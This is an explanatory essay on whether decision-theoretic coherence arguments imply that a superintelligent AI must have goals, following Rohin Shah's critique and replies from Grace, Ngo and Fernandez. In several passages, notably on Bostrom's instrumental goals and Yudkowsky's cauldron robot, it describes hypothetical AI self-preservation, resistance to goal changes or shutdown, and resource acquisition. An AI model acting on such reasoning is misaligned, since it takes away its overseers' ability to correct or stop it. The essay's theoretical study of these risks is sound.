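# Does Rationality Alone Require a Superintelligent Agent to Care About Anything?

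## The argument from rationality to goals

Coherence arguments in decision theory concern what an agent's preferences must be like for it to avoid defeating its own purposes. The usual conclusion is that such an agent chooses as though it had assigned a number to every possible outcome and picked the option with the highest average. Writers on the risks of artificial intelligence took up these arguments in the 2000s because they seemed to offer a way to reason about machines far more capable than any person before such machines existed. If every rational agent must have a certain structure, then a superintelligence (an agent that greatly exceeds humans in reasoning and planning) will have it too. The dispute is over whether that structure includes goals, in which case rationality alone would lead a superintelligent agent to care about something.

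Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in a post of 2018 that it would not. He put the point most plainly three years later, in a comment on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), where he laid out the argument he was attacking in four steps:

1. By hypothesis, there will be superintelligent agents.
2. A superintelligent agent will follow the principles of rationality, and so will satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) axioms.
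3. Therefore an observer can model it as an expected-utility maximiser.
4. Therefore it will pursue convergent instrumental subgoals.

Convergent instrumental subgoals are means that help with almost any end, such as staying in existence and acquiring resources. Shah's fourth step adds that the agent kills everyone along the way. He recalled hearing such arguments fairly often. He objects that the first step assumes only an intelligent agent, the last describes an agent that wants things, and no step in between introduces those wants. Shah thinks the argument works if it also assumes at the start that the agent cares about things, and that those things are probably simple. Grace had reconstructed the argument with a first premise that begins "Whatever things you care about". Shah replied that she had misidentified the argument he was criticizing, since her version assumes from the start that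 the agent cares about things.

### Preferences, lotteries and the theorem

The second step rests on mathematics that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. An outcome is anything the agent's preferences rank, whether it is ending up with an apple or the whole course of the universe, and the mathematics works the same for both. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. A coin flip for an orange or a plum is a lottery, and a sure apple is a lottery with one outcome at probability 1. Preferences compare lotteries. X ≽ Y means that the agent finds X at least as good as Y, and X ≻ Y means that it finds X strictly better.

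A history is the full sequence of observations and actions up to some moment, and a policy is a rule that gives the agent's action after every possible history. For a chess program, the history is the moves so far, and the policy gives its next move after any sequence of moves it could face. Von Neumann and Morgenstern did not need these terms, but they are necessary in the AI debate because the axioms concern a machine's preferences, while people can observe only part of its policy.

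There are four axioms. The expression pX + (1 − p)Z stands for the lottery that gives X with probability p and Z otherwise.

- Completeness: for any lotteries X and Y, either X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X, or both.
- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.
- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any lottery Z and any p strictly between 0 and 1.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, strictly between 0 and 1, such that pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ Y and Y ≻ qX + (1 − q)Z.

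Completeness requires an agent to prefer one of any two options or be indifferent between them. Independence requires an agent that prefers X to Y to also prefer a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. Continuity rules out outcomes so good or so bad that no change in the odds could offset them.

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u, from outcomes to numbers, such that

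X ≽ Y exactly when E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)].

Here u is the agent's utility function, and E[u(X)] is the expected utility of X, which is the sum of each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. One way to find u is to assign 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. The utility of an outcome in between is then the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between having that outcome for certain and taking a gamble with chance p of the best and 1 − p of the worst. The scale is arbitrary, so doubling every utility or adding a million to each doesn't change the agent's choices.

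Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). An agent values an apple at 1, an orange at 2 and a plum at 0.5. Someone offers to take its apple and flip a fair coin, giving it an orange for heads or three plums for tails. If the values of the plums add up, the gamble is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 1.5 = 1.75, which is more than the apple. Both prizes are worth more than the apple, so the agent should accept whatever the probabilities are. If the prize for tails is a single plum, the probabilities affect the decision. With a fair coin, the gamble is worth 1.25, and the agent should still accept. With a coin that lands heads only a quarter of the time, it is worth 0.875, and the agent should keep its apple.

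Shah suggests thinking of the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly. Four fruits make six pairs, and fully describing an arbitrary agent's choices means listing its pick from each pair. If the choices are transitive, a ranking of the four fruits is enough. If lotteries are allowed, the number of possible comparisons becomes infinite, but four numbers, one for each fruit, still determine every choice of an agent that satisfies the axioms. The axioms allow any four numbers, so they do not imply that an agent prefers apples to plums, or two apples to one.

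The agent does not need to have the numbers in its head, either. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator who has $100 million to spend and cares only about saving as many lives as possible. Setting aside complications with options too large for the remaining budget, Robert's choices must fit some consistent price per life, since otherwise he could save more people with the same money. If he accepts every option below $500,000 per life, refuses every option above $600,000, and never meets one in between, then prices of $510,000 and $590,000 fit his choices equally well. Robert may also find the idea of putting a price on life repugnant. An expected-utility representation likewise describes an agent's choices, whatever produces them.

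### Money pumps

None of this gives an agent a reason to satisfy the axioms. The usual reason given is that agents who violate them lose things they value, and the standard example is an agent with cyclic preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, each strongly enough to pay a penny for the fruit it prefers. It starts with an apple and pays a trader a penny to swap it for a cherry. It then pays a penny to swap the cherry for a banana, and another to swap the banana for an apple. The agent now has the fruit it began with and three fewer pennies, and the trader can repeat the cycle.

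A money pump is a series of trades like this, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off by its own preferences. The agent has followed a dominated strategy, because refusing every trade would have left it with the same apple and three more pennies. Stephen Omohundro, a computer scientist who wrote early papers on the behaviour of advanced AI, gave an example with cities. In the version quoted in Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a traveller prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco and San Jose to Oakland, and wastes a lot of money on taxis. The idea is older than the AI debate. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* opens in 1955 with a dean who has three contracts on his desk and a candidate who slips him $20 to exchange a full professorship at $5,000 for an assistant professorship at $6,000.

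Cycles violate transitivity. For independence Yudkowsky uses the Allais paradox, a pair of choices from experimental psychology. Most people prefer a certain $1 million (1A) to a 90% chance of $5 million (1B). Most people also prefer a 45% chance of $5 million (2B) to a 50% chance of $1 million (2A). No utility function fits both preferences. The first means that

u($1m) > 0.9 u($5m) + 0.1 u($0).

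Halve both sides, add 0.5 u($0) to each, and the result is

0.5 u($1m) + 0.5 u($0) > 0.45 u($5m) + 0.55 u($0),

which is a preference for 2A over 2B.

The pump uses a switch with positions A and B, initially set to A. A coin flip will decide whether the agent gets nothing or plays the gamble the switch selects, 1A or 1B. Before the flip, the agent is in effect choosing between 2A and 2B, and it prefers 2B, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the flip lets it play, it is choosing between 1A and 1B, and it prefers 1A, so it pays a second penny to move the switch back. If the flip gives it nothing, it has still lost the first penny. In both cases, it would have done better to leave the switch at A.

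These demonstrations assume that the agent wants its pennies. Yudkowsky acknowledges this in a footnote, and suggests that a sceptic think of the penny as standing for time, which an effective agent could have spent on something else it wanted. The demonstrations also assume that the agent's preferences are only over fruit and money. An agent that liked going round the circle for its own sake would have got something it wanted for its three pennies. Philosophers also dispute whether a pump of this kind exists for every violation, and completeness is the hardest case.

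Yudkowsky calls the demonstrations intuitive arguments that a coherence theorem ought to exist, not proofs. For proofs, he points to results such as the statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which shows, roughly, that any rule for acting on observations either matches Bayesian updating from some prior or is strictly worse than a rule that does. A reviewer commenting under Yudkowsky's essay complains that technically educated critics keep treating VNM as the whole subject, even though it is debatable whether VNM is a coherence theorem at all. The complaint is partly fair to raise against Shah's second step, because the VNM theorem does not involve domination. Shah replied that he had picked VNM because it was the best understood of these theorems and the one he saw people misuse most often, and that he was about 98% confident that no other would change his objection. Wald's theorem,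 at least, supports his view, because it assumes a measure of how bad each possible error is, and so assumes that the agent already cares about something.

### Why a superintelligence should look coherent

People often violate the axioms and mostly get by, so expecting a superintelligence to do better requires a separate argument. Yudkowsky gives one in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Every violation of coherence corresponds to some dominated behaviour, and some violations are so easy to compute that a human could predict them. If an agent has undergone optimisation strong and general enough to remove dominated behaviour wherever an easily computable alternative exists, the violations humans could predict are already gone. People studying the finished agent should therefore not expect to be able to name in advance a specific violation it will commit.

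The conclusion is about how the agent looks to people. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation to achieve, so a superintelligence may well be going in circles somewhere. But if avoiding those circles is too hard for it, people will not see them either. Shah agrees that the agent could notice any failure that humans could notice, but adds that it might knowingly leave a failure alone because repairing it would use more resources than it saved. Humans might then see the failure, and the argument shows only that they could not exploit it.

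How far to trust this argument depends on how the agent came about. Yudkowsky put only a 75% probability on the claim that any agent powerful enough to matter for human survival will have been through strong, general optimisation. Whether a strategy is dominated, and so counts as a failure, also depends on what the agent values. Greater intelligence explains why an agent would notice that it had spent three pennies to get back its own apple. But the agent would change its behaviour only if it preferred to keep the pennies, in which case it already cares about something.

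### From a utility function to survival and resources

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the last step its best-known form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain instrumental aims would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. For example, an agent with a goal that extends some way into the future can usually do more for that goal if it still exists later, so it has a reason to preserve itself even if it places no value on its own survival. It has a similar reason to prevent changes to its goals, because a future self with other goals would pursue those instead.

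In *The AI Alignment Problem*, a 2016 talk at Stanford, Yudkowsky described a robot whose utility function is 1 if a cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Although the task seems finite, the robot keeps pouring because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full, and each further bucket makes it very slightly more likely. It may also build other robots to finish the job in case something happens to it. Nobody gave the robot a wish to survive or reproduce, but this utility function gives it a reason to do both if it is capable enough to see the options. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published an abridged transcript of the talk as *AI Alignment*.

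With a different utility function they might not follow. Bostrom's thesis is about agents that have final goals, and Yudkowsky's robot is built with a goal, whereas Shah's third step establishes only that some utility function exists. Shah illustrates the difference with an imagined universe without chance, whose future the AI can predict perfectly. If superintelligent AI is dangerous in our universe, it should be dangerous in that one too. But a universe without chance has no lotteries, so most of the VNM axioms have nothing to apply to, and the rest require only that the agent rank outcomes without going in circles. It would be very odd if a threat to humanity followed from that.

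### Who claimed that coherence creates goals

It is hard to find anyone who explicitly asserts the four-step argument. Omohundro, whose two 2008 papers Bostrom credits as the pioneering work on instrumental goals, did not. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he makes goals part of his definition of an artificial intelligence, which is a system that has goals and tries to accomplish them by acting in the world. He then argues that such a system will want to be rational, will turn its goals into a utility function, and will protect that function from modification.

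Yudkowsky's talk is a closer match. It opens by describing as "objects of concern" artificial intelligences that make very good decisions in pursuit of the goals their programmers gave them. A few minutes later, after the examples of the taxi rides and the switch, he tells the audience that sufficiently advanced agents will behave as if they had consistent utility functions, without repeating the opening condition. Shah cites this talk as giving the impression that the argument works. He grants that a careful listener can find the assumption in the phrase "objects of concern", but thinks it is easy to miss.

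Yudkowsky's 2017 essay can support either reading. He writes that nobody has proved by pure logic that Robert must want to save as many lives as possible, and he states the general result for an agent that is trying to optimise something. But he closes by recommending utility functions as the default guess about how any sufficiently advanced machine intelligence would look to humans, and he does not make that guess conditional on what the machine wants.

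One critical review of Shah's 2018 post agrees that VNM and similar theorems do not imply goal-directed behaviour, but denies that Yudkowsky ever said they did. The reviewer reads him as claiming only that a goal-directed agent must maximise expected utility, and that expected utility is therefore the right mathematics for such agents. Shah replied that it hardly mattered whether the texts made the stronger claim, because readers came away believing it. A year after the post, he said that reading it a little over two years earlier would have helped him a great deal. The wording of the talk and the essay mostly supports the reviewer's account of what Yudkowsky meant. The evidence about what readers believed is only anecdotal, though another reviewer called the post very surprising, which suggests that its point was new to them.

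Shah expects that people will probably build goal-directed systems. He describes his objection as a limit on which arguments can support that expectation, and he did not offer it as a reason to think AI is safe. Someone who reached 99% confidence from the VNM theorem alone should become less confident, but someone with other grounds may not need to change their view.

The first step is a hypothesis and is not in dispute. The second holds only if an agent must satisfy all four axioms, including completeness, to avoid sure losses, and only if it has something to lose. The third is trivial unless some behaviour would fail to count as maximising expected utility. Shah's 2018 post gives a short proof that, on one natural definition of outcomes, no behaviour would fail. The fourth holds only if the agent has preferences about how the world turns out, and if survival and resources would help satisfy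 them. If logic cannot supply such preferences, the argument needs a premise about where they come from, whether that is the agent's builders, its training, or competition with other agents.

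## Why any behaviour maximises some utility function

Shah's proof that every behaviour maximises some utility function takes only a few lines. It works as long as the function can be defined over whole histories, including the agent's own actions.

### Building the function from the policy

Take any policy π, and write π(h) for the action it gives after history h. Shah defines a utility function as follows:

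U(h, a) = 1 if π(h) = a, and U(h, a) = 0 otherwise.

The trivial utility function for a policy π gives an agent one point for each step where it does what π prescribes, and the agent's utility for a whole run is the sum of those points.

To see that π maximises it, consider a run of T steps. No step is worth more than 1, so no policy can score more than T. An agent that follows π earns its point at every step, whatever it observes along the way, so it scores T for certain. Any other policy σ has an expected score of

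P(σ matches π at step 1) + P(σ matches π at step 2) + … + P(σ matches π at step T).

Each of these probabilities is at most 1, so the sum reaches T only if σ matches π in every situation that σ has some chance of reaching. Therefore, whatever π is like, it has the highest expected utility, and any policy with some chance of behaving differently has less.

One of Shah's examples is a robot that constantly twitches. In reply to a commenter, he defined it as a random number generator hooked up to motor controls. Suppose the generator has already produced a list of numbers, and the first three make the robot move left, left, right. The robot's trivial utility function gives one point for each move that matches the list. The robot follows the list and scores 3, while the seven other possible sequences of three moves score 2 or less. So the robot maximises its utility function, although the list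 came from a random number generator.

This argument depends on the list existing in advance. If the robot in effect tossed a coin at every step, no utility function would make the coin-tossing better than every fixed sequence of moves, because the expected utility of a mixture is an average of the utilities of the sequences in it. A function that gives 1 to both left and right would fit the robot, but it would also fit a robot that always went left. Counting each toss as an observation solves the problem, since the robot then has a definite action after every history.

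The same method works for the agent with cyclic preferences that paid three pennies to get its own apple back. No utility function over fruit and money fits that agent, but a function over histories does if it assigns one point for each trade the agent accepts. The agent then scores 3 for making all three trades and 0 for keeping its pennies.

Shah infers that we can't tell whether a system has goals from the fact that it maximises some utility function, because the twitching robot maximises one too. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply by Ronny Fernandez, accepts this inference as technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. Grace, who uses her own example of a twitching creature, points out that the observation that any behaviour maximises some utility function was not new. One commenter under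 Shah's post recalled having named such a function the Texas Sharpshooter Utility Function, after the marksman who fires at a barn and then paints a target around the holes, to imply that the concept was useless. It is useless for predicting what an agent will do next, since nobody can write the function down without already knowing the agent's policy.

### When the run can end early

Shah acknowledged that Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) had used a similar construction for a different purpose in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They proposed learning a reward function from a user's feedback and then training an agent by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a policy so that it collects more reward. They hoped the right reward function could remove every bad incentive on a long list, such as an incentive to disable the off-switch, and they wanted to show that such a function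 exists.

Leike and colleagues start their proof from H, the set of histories in which the agent behaves as the user intends. If H is not empty, some reward function makes every optimal policy stay within H with probability 1. Their trivial example rewards the agent every few steps if and only if its history so far belongs to H. They treat the existence of a suitable function as the easy part, and go on to ask whether a learned model could represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the trained agent would end up close enough to H.

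One of the paper's authors commented under Shah's post that his version leaves out a feature of the original, in which the reward depends on the whole history up to that point. The reward in Shah's formula depends only on whether the latest action is the one the policy would take, so an agent can make up for one departure by matching the policy later. If departing early also keeps the run from ending, the agent can earn more total reward than it would by always following the policy.

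Suppose the robot stands on a table whose edge is two moves to its left. Its list reads left, left, right, left, right, and a run lasts five steps unless the robot falls off. If it follows the list, it falls off on its second move and scores 2. If it instead moved right on the second step and followed the list otherwise, it would stay on the table and score 4, earning points at steps 1, 3, 4 and 5. Following the list therefore no longer maximises the function built from it.

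The correction gives a point only if every action so far, including the present one, matches the policy. The swerving robot then earns one point for its first move and nothing afterwards. In general, a policy that first departs from π at step k earns k − 1 points in total, while an agent that follows π earns at least k. Shah accepted the correction and explained that he had been assuming runs that never end, for which either version works if later points count for progressively less, so that the totals stay finite.

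Another fix is to score each action that π prescribes as 0 and any other action as −1. An agent that follows π then scores 0 however long it lasts, and no policy can score higher.

| Scoring rule | Follows the list and falls | Swerves at step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for each action that matches the list | 2 | 4 |
| 1 for each step while the whole history matches | 2 | 1 |
| 0 for a matching action, −1 for any other | 0 | −1 |

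The table example also bears on a commenter's worry that a robot maximising its chance of twitching in the future might try to avoid breaking down, and might gather resources to make sure of it. Shah agreed that a superintelligence with that aim would be a threat, but he had not built the robot to maximise anything. He had described its behaviour and then found a utility function that matched it. If the robot breaks down, the matching function assigns 1 to its breaking down at that exact moment. An agent designed to maximise the score in the first row would swerve away from the edge, whereas a robot with motors wired to random numbers goes over it.

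### What the theorem adds

In the universe without chance that Shah imagined, the VNM theorem has very little content, since it requires only that the ranking of histories have no cycles. An observer who sees one run can always supply such a ranking by putting the history that happened at the top and all the others tied below it.

The proof for the trivial utility function also holds when outcomes depend on chance, because an agent that follows π earns its points whatever happens. Even the agent in the Allais example, which pays a penny to move the switch to B and another to move it back, maximises the trivial function for its own policy. An agent's choices can violate the axioms only when the same outcome appears in more than one choice, and two complete histories that contain different offers are always different outcomes.

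Where outcomes do recur, the theorem rules out a lot of behaviour. Suppose a machine prefers A to B and B to C, and is indifferent between B for certain and a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C. If u(A) = 1 and u(C) = 0, then u(B) must be 0.4, which determines infinitely many other choices. The axioms require the machine to prefer a 41% chance of A, with C otherwise, to a sure B, and a sure B to a 39% chance of A. They also require it to prefer an even gamble between A and B, worth 0.7, to a 65% chance of A with C otherwise, worth 0.65.

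Shah sees the theorem as a way to describe an agent's choices compactly, which saves more space as the number of outcomes grows. N outcomes make N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so listing the agent's choice for every pair of 1,000 outcomes takes 499,500 entries, even without gambles. A utility function needs only 1,000 numbers, one for each outcome, to cover both those choices and the gambles.

The axioms don't determine which outcomes get higher utilities. If A is a world where the machine controls every power station and C is one where it has switched itself off, a machine that prefers C satisfies the axioms as well as one that prefers A. Shah thinks the danger from AI depends almost entirely on how a machine ranks outcomes like these, so he would not expect the theorem to strengthen the case that AI is dangerous.

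### How finely to describe an option

Philosophers had worked through the same difficulty before it came up in discussions of AI. Shah later read the philosopher James Dreier's 1996 article *Rational preference* and said it contained basically all the technical content of his own post. Dreier asks whether decision theory can serve as a theory of practical rationality. The question matters most to Humeans, who agree with David Hume that reason does not determine what people should want. If they are right, being rational is mostly a matter of being consistent, and decision theory should explain what consistency requires.

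Dreier considers "maximise expected utility" misleading advice, because someone who satisfies the axioms is already maximising a utility function and someone who violates them has none to maximise. He would tell people to attend to the axioms instead. But whether a set of choices satisfies the axioms depends on which options count as the same, so that has to be decided first.

The philosopher John Broome gives a well-known example in *Weighing Goods* (1991). Maurice can spend his holiday in Rome, in the mountains or at home. He picks Rome over the mountains because mountaineering frightens him, home over Rome because sightseeing bores him, and the mountains over home because he would feel like a coward if he stayed behind. His preferences seem to go in a circle, but they don't if staying at home after turning down Rome and staying at home after turning down the mountains count as different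 options. Maurice then ranks staying at home instead of going to Rome first, followed by Rome, the mountains, and staying at home instead of going to the mountains.

This seems a fair description of Maurice, but the same device can make anyone's choices consistent. Suppose a person chooses X over Y on Monday, Y over Z on Tuesday and Z over X on Wednesday. Monday's Y and Tuesday's Y were offered on different days and against different alternatives. If such differences make them separate options, the person has faced six options in three unconnected pairs, so the preferences cannot form a circle. Dreier calls this approach Fine Individuation and warns that it threatens to trivialise the axioms. The trivial utility function takes this approach to its limit by treating each action after each history as a separate option.

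Broome answers that two options count as different only if they differ in a way that justifies a preference between them. Otherwise, rationality requires indifference. Cowardice may justify a preference, in which case Maurice is consistent. The day of the week usually doesn't, so a person who swaps fruit in a circle and gives the day as the reason has irrational preferences.

Broome's rule rules out the trivial function for the robot but does not show that the robot is irrational. Whether a motor turns left or right on the third step, with no further consequences, hardly justifies a preference. The eight possible sequences of moves therefore count as one outcome, and a function that gives 3 to one sequence and 0 to another assigns different numbers to the same outcome. A function that gives every sequence the same number is still available. It represents the robot as indifferent, and an agent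 that is indifferent between everything satisfies all four axioms whatever it does.

The rule also needs a standard for which differences justify a preference. The axioms cannot provide one, because they apply only after someone has decided which options count as different. Broome makes this objection to Humeans, who think rationality requires consistency but does not determine what is worth wanting. The argument from superintelligence to goals has the same problem, because it is supposed to start from rationality alone.

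Dreier looks to the agent for a standard of how finely to distinguish options. As Shah summarises his solution, one asks people whether they were in fact distinguishing the options so finely, and calls them inconsistent if they were not. Their choices could not answer that question. Nobody can offer Maurice a choice between staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going to the mountains, because what he has turned down depends on what was on offer. Dreier calls a preference between two such options impractical, and argues that no possible behaviour could reveal it. For a machine, an investigator would have to rely on its own reports or examine its internal workings. Either might show which differences mattered to the machine, but the axioms would not have supplied that information.

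### Choices the agent never faces

A critic of Shah's post called it wildly misleading to say that all behaviour can be rationalised as expected-utility maximisation. The critic argued that the claim weakens once someone specifies what a system would do in situations that do not arise, and that people can often do this quite well in practice. Shah agreed that maximisation is not vacuous if that behaviour is known. He said he might have to change his title, which made a claim about goal-directed behaviour, to "Coherence arguments do not imply AI risk", but he thought the post would be effectively the same.

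Shah may have conceded too much here. A policy gives an action after every possible history, including those that never occur. Suppose the robot's list has left as its second move, and someone pushes the robot to the right on its first step, against the list. The utility function subtracts 1 for each departure from the list, so moving left after the push loses nothing and moving right loses a point. The robot would move left, which still maximises the function. The same holds after any other interference. So even someone who knew the entire policy could not use it to find a behaviour that maximises no utility function.

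Counterfactual choices become informative when the observer also decides which outcomes count as the same across them. Suppose an agent chooses between pairs of fruits, never declares a tie, and only the type of fruit counts. Three fruits make three pairs and so eight possible patterns of choice, of which six are rankings and two are cycles. Ten fruits make 45 pairs and about 35 trillion patterns, but only 3,628,800 of those are rankings. An agent that tossed a coin for each pair would produce a ranking about once in ten million tries. If an agent's 45 choices form a ranking, that is strong evidence that something other than chance orders them.

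The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli* swimming in search of food. It has limited resources and must use them efficiently, so the critic expected coherence theorems to make falsifiable predictions about it. For instance, a bacterium that used ten units of energy to reach one patch of sugar when it could have reached an identical patch with five would be getting less sugar than it could. Shah agreed that in concrete cases like this the necessary assumptions, such as what counts as a limited resource, are often easy and obvious. He also agreed that the theorems might help to distinguish systems that behave like agents from those that don't.

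His objection concerned an argument that assumes only that the agent is intelligent. He asked the critic how anyone would get from that assumption to the machine's counterfactual behaviour. One could try to define its preferences by which of two histories it would choose given plenty of time to think. Shah had already objected in the 2018 post that the same definition could be applied to a thermostat or a rock. Anyone who replies that a rock cannot choose would have to explain what choosing is in a way that includes the AI and leaves out the rock.

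## What it means for an agent to care, and whether intelligence requires it

People have proposed several accounts of what a machine that chooses has that a rock lacks. On the behavioural account, an agent cares about something if its choices fit a utility function. On the predictive account, it cares if ascribing goals to it is the best way to predict what it does. On the stored-function account, it cares if it contains an explicit utility function and uses it to choose. On the planning account, it cares if it generates possible plans, predicts and scores their results, and carries out the plan that scores best.

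The predictive account goes back to the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A person takes what Dennett called the intentional stance when they predict what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. The alternatives are to predict its behavior from the laws of physics or from its design. Someone playing against a chess computer has no time to trace the currents in its circuits or run its code by hand, but can often guess its reply by asking which move is best. Dennett rejected describing a lectern as wanting to stay where it is, because that description doesn't help anyone predict anything they couldn't predict already.

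For Dennett, having beliefs and desires amounts to being predictable in this way. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* considers the merits of both instrumentalist and realist views of agency. Roughly, an instrumentalist ascribes goals to a system when that is useful, while a realist asks whether the system has the internal states that the description mentions. The stored-function and planning accounts are realist, because a system satisfies them only if its internals work in a certain way.

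### Five test cases

A definition of caring can be tested on a rock, a thermostat that switches the heating on below 20 degrees and off above, a chess program that searches through possible moves and scores the resulting positions, and a route planner that finds a driver the fastest way home. Shah's 2018 post adds an idle predictor, which knows how the world will evolve and how to intervene to get different outcomes, but never acts on this knowledge. Random numbers might drive its motors, as they do in the twitching robot. Someone who looked inside could find a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the machine does.

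| | Choices fit a utility function | Best predicted by ascribing goals | Chooses by a stored utility function | Plans, predicts, scores and acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Yes | No | No | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Doubtful | No, only a target | No |
| Chess program | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Route planner | Yes | Yes | Yes | All but the acting |
| Idle predictor | Yes | No | No | No |

The behavioural account can't distinguish the rock from anything else, because the trivial utility function fits every case. The other three accounts lead to the same conclusions about the rock, the chess program and the idle predictor, but are hard to apply to the thermostat and the route planner.

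One can predict the thermostat by supposing that it wants the room at 20 degrees, but the switching rule is just as short and at least as accurate. If someone holds a candle under the sensor in a cold room, the heating goes off, as the rule predicts. One could keep the goal by adding that the thermostat now believes the room is warm, but this "belief" only repeats the sensor reading. The route planner does rank routes by a stored measure, travel time, and asking which route is fastest is a good way to predict its output, but a person does the driving.

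Whether a game-playing program counts as goal-directed also depends on how it works. In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, a companion to his 2018 post, Shah compares two tic-tac-toe programs. One uses the rules to choose its move by minimax, which assumes that both players will make their best moves from then on. The other looks up its move in a table that covers every position. The two programs play identically. But if the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the minimax program still plays perfectly, while the table program loses to any competent opponent.

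Shah concludes from this that ascribing a goal to an agent is a way of predicting what it will do in new circumstances. The standard worry about AI depends on such a prediction: that a machine with a goal will stop people from turning it off, even if nobody has tried to before. A commenter suggested that making the table must have required a goal. Shah agreed that the table's moves were chosen to serve some goal, but said the AI itself need not have that goal. A bottle cap likewise serves its maker's purpose without having a purpose of its own.

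One could also say the table has the goal of following its own entries. Shah doesn't want to count this as a goal, or picking actions whose names begin with the letter A, but he admits he has no theory of which goals should count. Without such a theory, the predictive account is partly a matter of judgement.

Shah's letter-A agent is also a problem for anyone who identifies goals with search. It may search through all its actions and choose the one that scores best, yet it isn't trying to bring anything about. The planning account requires the score to depend on an action's predicted results, so it excludes this agent, which looks only at the action's name. Shah says that many people are goal-directed although no goal for choosing actions is built into their brains. He concludes that searching for the best-scoring action is neither necessary nor sufficient for being goal-directed. The planning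 account could still cover people if it allowed the scoring to be rough and to change with mood, but the stored-function account could not.

Even so, a stored utility function is good evidence of goals. Shah expects an agent that maximises one to be goal-directed most of the time, because people can write down only relatively simple functions, which tend to produce goal-directed behaviour. But in the 2018 post itself, *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, he treats explicit reward maximisers separately from goal-directed agents, and suggests that people could try to build systems that are neither, to avoid the problems of both.

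### Health points

The AI researcher Richard Ngo thinks nobody has found a replacement for the failed behavioural account. Grace had tried, arguing that an observer may be able to rationalise a series of actions as coherent, but that whether the agent is coherent depends on the preferences and beliefs it actually has. Ngo objected that she had not said what preferences and beliefs are. In a footnote, Grace suggests that something may count as a preference if it tends to produce actions favouring some outcomes over others across a range of circumstances, but this again defines preferences by behaviour. Ngo sympathised, because he thinks cognitive science doesn't yet know enough to do better. But he concluded that a stronger argument that advanced AI will maximise expected utility would not help until someone explains what it means for a real machine to do so.

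He compared expected utility to the health points of game characters, who die when their points reach zero. Someone could prove theorems about health points in a certain class of games, such as that having more is always good. Real people also die if they take enough damage, so health points have something to do with health. But nobody knows how to map them onto a human body, and anyone who substituted "health points" for "health" would be hiding their confusion behind mathematics.

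Daniel Kokotajlo, another writer on AI risk, used the analogy to argue the other side. He imagined theorems showing that doctors who must decide which patients to treat first do best by assigning each patient a number of health points. Similar injuries would take away similar numbers of points, so that a bullet in the thigh would take five from anyone, and a patient who reached zero would very probably die. Kokotajlo thought this would be a massive step forward, even though the theorems would assume the idea of damage and not explain it. Ngo agreed that it would be great if it helped doctors to prioritise, and likened it to the way economists use utilities. But he worried that a doctor who set out to build an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would understand less about cells, tissues and metabolic pathways as a result. He thinks people who reason about the design of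 advanced AI in terms of utilities make much the same mistake.

Another commenter, Adam Shimi, hoped to repair the concept by using assumptions about how the agent thinks to restrict which utility functions count. A function that encodes only one exact trajectory doesn't look like a goal. Ngo replied with what he called a loose analogy to symbolic AI, the early approach of programming machines with explicit symbols and rules. He said its main project had been to turn internal concepts into mathematics, and that it had failed badly. Shimi expected the task to be easier for someone trying only to understand behaviour than for someone trying to build a more capable machine.

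Someone arguing that a superintelligence will have goals needs only coarse predictions, such as whether the machine will resist being switched off, so their position is more like the triage doctor's than the liver designer's. But counting health points is useful in triage because patients can be harmed, and it would be pointless for a rock. Likewise, counting a machine's utilities is informative only if there is already some reason to think it has goals.

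### Fernandez's repair

In *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, Fernandez tries to supply such a reason by asking instead when it is a good idea to model something as an expected-utility maximiser. People model chess programs that way but not bottle caps, and he thinks this is why chess programs seem goal-directed.

Fernandez distinguishes two reasons to model a system as having goals. The model may save the observer time or computation, even if it is less accurate than tracing the mechanism, or it may give a shorter description. Suppose someone has to send a friend a computer program that predicts the twitching robot. One program prints "twitch" over and over. Another models the whole world and works out which movement maximises a trivial utility function built from the twitches' effects. The second program is much longer and predicts no better, so the robot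 isn't goal-directed. He expects a chess program to be better described in terms of goals.

The time saved depends on the observer, and the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. Fernandez points out that changing the language alters how goal-directed a system appears by at most a fixed amount. But that amount could still be larger than the difference in length between the two descriptions, and then the choice of language would determine whether the system counts as goal-directed.

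Fernandez then links goals back to danger. An observer who knows what a system is maximising better than they know its specific behaviour can often predict it best by imagining what they would do with the same goal, which would usually include pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals. He also thinks the best way to model most systems more intelligent than oneself will be as expected-utility maximisers or something close. That claim would connect intelligence to goals, but he leaves the argument for it to another post.

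Shah replied that the definition was close to one he had suggested himself, but that an argument for AI risk based on it would also apply to laptops. The best model many people without technical training have of a laptop is that it is pursuing some goal, and many of his relatives talk about theirs this way, but that gives them no reason to worry that their laptops will take over the world. Shah also considered the two posts compatible, since he had wanted people to base their arguments on goal-directedness instead of utility maximisation, and Fernandez does so.

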